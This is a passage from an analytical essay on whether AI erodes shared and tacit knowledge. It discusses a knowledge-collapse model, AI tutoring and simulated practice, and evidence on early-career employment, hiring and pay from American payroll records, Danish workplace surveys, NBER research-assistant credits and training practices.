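MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds behave and how much risk she can afford. Each kind of knowledge is of little use without the other. People who put effort into learning about their own case also add a little to the shared knowledge. The paper gives the example of an engineer who fixes a rare bug and then posts the solution online. The engineer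 benefits from the fix, but the post mostly benefits other people, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

AI that gives advice on a person's particular case reduces their incentive to learn. Shared knowledge then goes out of date faster than people renew it, and once it is poor, people gain even less from learning.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to a collapse. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, sketch the basic equation, in which next year's shared knowledge is what survives from this year plus what people's effort adds. Suppose a tenth goes out of date every year and

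next year's shared knowledge = 0.9 × this year's + 0.1 × learning effort

Suppose the quality of a decision is shared knowledge multiplied by information about the case, and shared knowledge starts at 0.8. If effort stays the same, shared knowledge drifts towards the level of effort. People with AI choose to learn only while shared knowledge is at least 0.5.

| | Learning effort | Information about the case | Decision quality at first | Shared knowledge in the long run | Decision quality in the long run |
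|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Fairly accurate AI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Very accurate AI | 0.4, later 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The fairly accurate AI is the best of the three in the long run. The very accurate one looks best at first, and for fourteen years decisions are better than without AI. In the fourteenth year shared knowledge drops below 0.5, people stop learning, and nothing renews that knowledge. The AI's advice on each case is still perfect, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

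In the full model, this outcome occurs only if the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold and people cut their effort sharply when AI improves. Where people keep learning, as in professions with compulsory training, AI reduces shared knowledge but does not eliminate it.

The model implies an unusual policy, a limit on how accurate AI advice may be. If shared knowledge has already collapsed, say to 0.3 in the example, a limit alone isn't enough, because people with the fairly accurate AI would still not bother to learn. A temporary ban would force them to learn. With effort at 0.8, shared knowledge would pass 0.5 after five years, and the fairly accurate AI could then return. The MIT initiative describes the same two phases, a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

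I find the cap hard to defend on present evidence. It would deliberately give patients or investors worse advice now to prevent a collapse that depends on how much people cut their effort. Kallel and El Louadi, who also consider the cap politically infeasible, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how large that cut would be. The model's other recommendation, better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, is much safer. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off and makes a collapse less likely.

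Kallel and El Louadi also question whether the shared stock of knowledge is shrinking. They cite a study that found questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may have stopped working problems out in public, as the model predicts, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically.

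Their other main objection is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, although it already has. Brookings, which is sceptical about AI and discovery, counts AlphaFold's work on the shapes of proteins as a real success. According to the MIT initiative, collapse becomes less likely if AI adds to the stock of general knowledge, but shared knowledge still erodes unless the addition is very large. The size of that addition is uncertain and may change quickly as AI improves.

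### Tutors, simulated practice and machines that learn the craft

AI could also teach people the skills that it threatens. Brookings calls the AI tutor the most serious reply to its own argument. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than those taught in a group. That is more than four times the senior lawyers' gain on the unaided review, and no AI experiment described so far found a comparable gain in unaided skill.

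Brookings answers that most people don't use AI as a tutor. It argues that students ask for the solution and would leave a product that refused for a competitor. This argument is about the market rather than what AI can do, and the experiments partly support it. But requests for answers seemed less common in the fraction trial that warned people of a test than in the one that didn't. An employer chooses the tool and can set such a test, so the problem may be easier to solve at work than on the open market if the employer expects to benefit from the skill.

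A tutor that only explains would mostly teach codified knowledge, but Polanyi's medical students also had to see patients. AI could also produce cases to practise on, as chess computers provide opponents, and comment on each attempt. Juniors could review a flawed draft like the one in the patent trial's final test every week, then compare their corrections with a senior lawyer's. With AI producing the drafts, a junior could review more flawed ones in a month than a firm would normally produce.

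Simulated practice can only contain what its designers or the AI know about the job, however, and an AI that gives poor feedback could teach bad habits. Brookings also points out that senior workers know their own firm's history and how it deals with its clients and problems, which a general simulator wouldn't include. Practice also takes time that a firm could spend on paid work, and employees can take the skills they learn to another employer.

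The most radical reply is that AI will learn the craft, so it will no longer matter much whether people pass it on. In Ide's model, the problem begins when novices lose the chance to work with the best experts. If an AI could acquire those experts' tacit knowledge, every novice could work with a copy of it, and good methods would spread faster than apprenticeship allows. The support tool spread good methods in this way on a small scale.

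That tool still learned from people, so it would run short of new examples if everyone copied it, and it couldn't learn what experts would have discovered when customers or products changed. An AI that learns from results, such as whether the customer's problem was solved, depends much less on human examples. Learning from results is easier for a support chat, which ends within an hour, than for a patent claim, which a court may not examine for ten years.

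Even if this reply is right about output, Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that an AI doing the most expert part of a job would still open the job to more people and lower the pay of those who spent years learning it.

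## Data on jobs, hiring and pay

If AI substitutes for tacit knowledge, employers should want more beginners, and the pay gap between beginners and veterans should shrink. If AI complements tacit knowledge, employers should want more veterans and pay them a larger premium.

A fall in junior hiring fits the complement view but doesn't prove it, because AI can also take over beginners' work completely. If a support centre's tool answers all the easy questions, the centre may stop hiring the beginners who used to answer them, even if the tool doesn't help experienced staff.

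### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for more than 26 million workers at American employers. It reported that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 16% relative to the least exposed jobs, while older workers' employment had held steady.

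The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the records to June 2026. It includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each task. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are among the least exposed.

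Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the others (1 − 89 ÷ 110). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, much like everyone else's. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, so there is no sign of mass job loss.

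Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI as among those in the least exposed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios report, presents a similar idea for the whole economy, that AI may slow hiring rather than raise unemployment.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude model hand over whole tasks or work through them with it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people more often worked through tasks with Claude, employment growth among workers over 40 was slightly higher.

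To study tacit knowledge directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score 7,514 job descriptions from 1 to 10 for codified and for tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. Both results fit the complement view. But the model's instructions counted programming as codified and negotiation as tacit, although a senior programmer's sense of which design will cause trouble is surely tacit. Also, after adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation, the tacit result is still statistically significant but the codified result is not.

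### Comparing workers at the same firm

A lender might hire 10% fewer people of every kind because interest rates rose. If most of its young staff work in exposed jobs, young people in exposed jobs will fall behind nationally for a reason unrelated to AI. The comparison within firms subtracts whatever happened to a firm's young workers overall in a given month, which shows whether those in exposed jobs still did worse than colleagues of the same age in less exposed jobs.

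The 16% in this comparison is how far the less exposed group was ahead of the more exposed one. The underlying estimate was 15 log points, a logarithmic unit, which converts to a 14% fall for the more exposed group relative to the less exposed one.

The estimates have since become less stable. The table converts them into percentages and shows the fall for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth of jobs. The strict rules leave out firms with few young workers.

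| Version and sample rules | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, strict | 11% | 10% |
| August 2026, strict | 5% (could be chance) | 12% |
| August 2026, loose | 7% | 11% |

Much of the change comes from better data handling. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers now fill many of those gaps from the same worker's other months. They also match occupations to exposure scores more accurately. The new estimates should therefore be more trustworthy, but the estimated fall in the most exposed jobs has halved under the original rules. It is also now smaller than the fall in the second most exposed jobs. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed jobs to fall more, although the exposure scores are rough.

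The rise in the headline figure from 16% to 19% is not a like-for-like increase, because the 19% does not account for which firm people work for. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers acknowledge that the sensitivity of the within-firm estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

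In July 2026, young workers' employment in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower than a year before, the 34th month in a row with a fall, according to Richardson in ADP's monthly *Canaries Dashboard*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard of the same name, which tracks the same payroll data, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. With the fullest set of adjustments, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

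### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of jobs stayed close to 18 points. The most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the measure of rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rise affected office jobs.

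Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall in young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their employment in these jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took employment below its starting level. If firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped around late 2022. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the results, so the technology sector alone does not explain the fall.

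Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have harmed young graduates' skills or job prospects, with the effect wrongly attributed to AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't separate these explanations. The role of remote work is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll data and found the reverse.

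A more serious doubt is whether the pattern holds for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll sample also over-represents large firms and leaves out new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it.

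Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined national survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Hiring for jobs exposed to AI could still have fallen, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed.

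Together, the payroll records are good evidence that young people have found it harder to get office jobs exposed to AI at established American firms. They are weaker evidence that AI is the reason, and even weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

American payroll records show which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to the government's monthly records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation to compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after November 2022.

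Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several of these occupations. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots lost no more of them than other workplaces did. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at the encouraging workplaces, which make up 43% of the total. Even that worst case gives

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

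against an overall fall of about 0.6 points in the share. So adopting firms account for at most a quarter of the Danish decline.

The comparison is imperfect because about 40% of workers at workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor paid for them had used one at work anyway. Firms might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do their work later, and if both kinds of workplace do this, comparing them would not reveal the effect. The data end in December 2024, when the American decline had only recently become clear after full adjustment, and AI tools have improved a lot since then. The Danish study is the better guide to the effects of chatbot adoption in its first two years, but it is weak evidence about 2026.

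Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared adopting firms with others, in the United States, and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Brookings, they analysed data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms and found that adopters cut junior hiring sharply while senior employment hardly changed. They identified adopters from job advertisements asking for generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements reflect actual use. Firms that recruit AI specialists may be reorganising in other ways, and this method may miss firms where all staff use ChatGPT. The different measures of adoption could explain much of the disagreement, as could the different countries.

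### Pay

If AI had already changed the value of experience, the pay of experienced workers should be moving relative to that of beginners, but so far it has barely moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Among new hires, older people's starting pay rose a little faster in exposed jobs, while young people's showed no clear pattern. The results for new hires slightly favor the view that AI complements experience. The pay records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects.

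Average pay can change because of who is hired, even if nobody gets a raise. If a firm that used to hire three beginners at $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 now hires only the two higher-paid ones, beginners' average pay rises from $80,000 to $90,000. Young software developers' pay rose faster than their older colleagues' for a while after ChatGPT came out, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms cutting back on lower-paid beginners may be part of the reason.

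In Denmark, people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in pay or hours afterwards and can rule out an average effect above 2%. This holds even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

One Danish result fits the substitute view. Chatbot users moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. They most often moved into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications, so AI may have supplied know-how that newcomers lacked. However, people often change occupation because they have a better offer, so it would be fairer to compare them with people who changed occupation without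 using AI than with the whole workforce. Only about 3 of the 12 points come from moving into better-paid occupations.

Salaries change slowly, so freelance markets may give an earlier signal. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20 to 50% for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for novice freelancers also fell, even in work where AI helps people instead of replacing them, which counts somewhat against the idea that such help makes beginners more employable.

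### Research assistants in economics

Jobs data rarely show which tasks juniors have lost. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) examines one junior role in detail, the economics research assistant. These assistants clean data, write code and run the first estimates in return for training, a reference and modest pay. Current AI tools can do much of this work. Wallsten had Claude read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 to October 2026 and record whether each paper thanked a research assistant.

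The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. The share was unusually high in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the drop is 2 to 2.5 percentage points and only borderline significant. Economists who published in both periods thanked assistants 3 to 5 points less often after ChatGPT. Among papers that still thanked assistants, the number named did not fall.

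The largest drop was in the NBER's series on statistical methods. In 2026 only 2 of its 28 papers (7%) thanked a research assistant, compared with 29% to 52% in earlier years. In eight of the 28, the authors reported using AI. But Wallsten picked out this series after looking at all the series, and the same economists thanked assistants in about 7 of their 18 other papers that year, so they had not stopped employing assistants.

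Elsewhere, the drop doesn't match AI use. Credits in asset pricing papers fell by 10 points, but none of that programme's 2026 papers reported using AI. Their authors may have used it without saying so. Acknowledgments also depend on custom, and papers come out long after the work behind them. Tools that could carry out a whole analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025, so papers that relied on them are only starting to appear. For now, Wallsten's count is evidence against rapid replacement of research assistants, but not against slow replacement.

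### Fewer juniors without any loss of skill

None of these data measure skill. Payroll records and acknowledgments are used to count people, and pay depends on what employers need as well as on what workers can do. A profession that took on fewer beginners could run short of experts even if each member learned as much as before.

Suppose a profession normally hires 1,000 beginners a year, and 40% of them become experts within ten years. It could lose the same number of future experts in two different ways.

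| | Beginners hired | Share who become experts | New experts after ten years | Fall visible in hiring data | Fall visible in unaided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | – | – |
| Firms hire 19% fewer | 810 | 40% | 324 | Yes | No |
| AI does the work that taught beginners | 1,000 | 32.4% | 324 | No | Yes |

If a shortage of experts arises because firms hire fewer beginners, the remedy is to create more junior posts. More posts alone would not solve the problem if AI does the work that taught beginners, and firms would have to change how juniors use it. Real cases will probably involve both causes, and beginners may also end up learning from weaker experts, as in Ide's growth model. Firms that hire fewer people may also choose more promising ones, which would raise the share who become experts and offset some of the shortage.

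Stable employment at the Danish workplaces doesn't show that staff kept their skills, because nobody tested whether they could still do the job without a chatbot. The payroll gap doesn't show skill erosion either, since the young people who were never hired had no professional skills to lose.

### What employers and trainers have tried

The best data on employers' training come from Denmark, where the training taught people to use AI. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one every day. About a fifth said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of these three measures together on pay, total employment or the number of early-career jobs.

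Such training could help or harm unaided skill. It gets people to delegate more of their work, so they get less practice. But 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active policies had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere, and some of the new work was checking AI output. The senior patent lawyers who got better at reviewing had done a lot of similar checking. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other job tasks, but the survey doesn't show whether any of that time went to practice.

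Researchers have proposed ways to keep workers in practice, such as regular days without AI, but no published trial appears to have tested one in a workplace. The closest evidence is from Polish endoscopists, whose detection rate fell even though they had AI-free days. But the hospitals had arranged those days for a trial of the tool, not as training, and the fall may have had other causes.

Training bodies have an older tool, the unaided exam. German IT apprentices still take theirs without the internet, which gives them a reason to learn the work even if they can use ChatGPT the rest of the year. Brosch and colleagues' trial can't show whether the exam protects learning, because every apprentice faced the same one. An exam at the end of training also doesn't help qualified workers who lose the skill later, unless their profession retests them.
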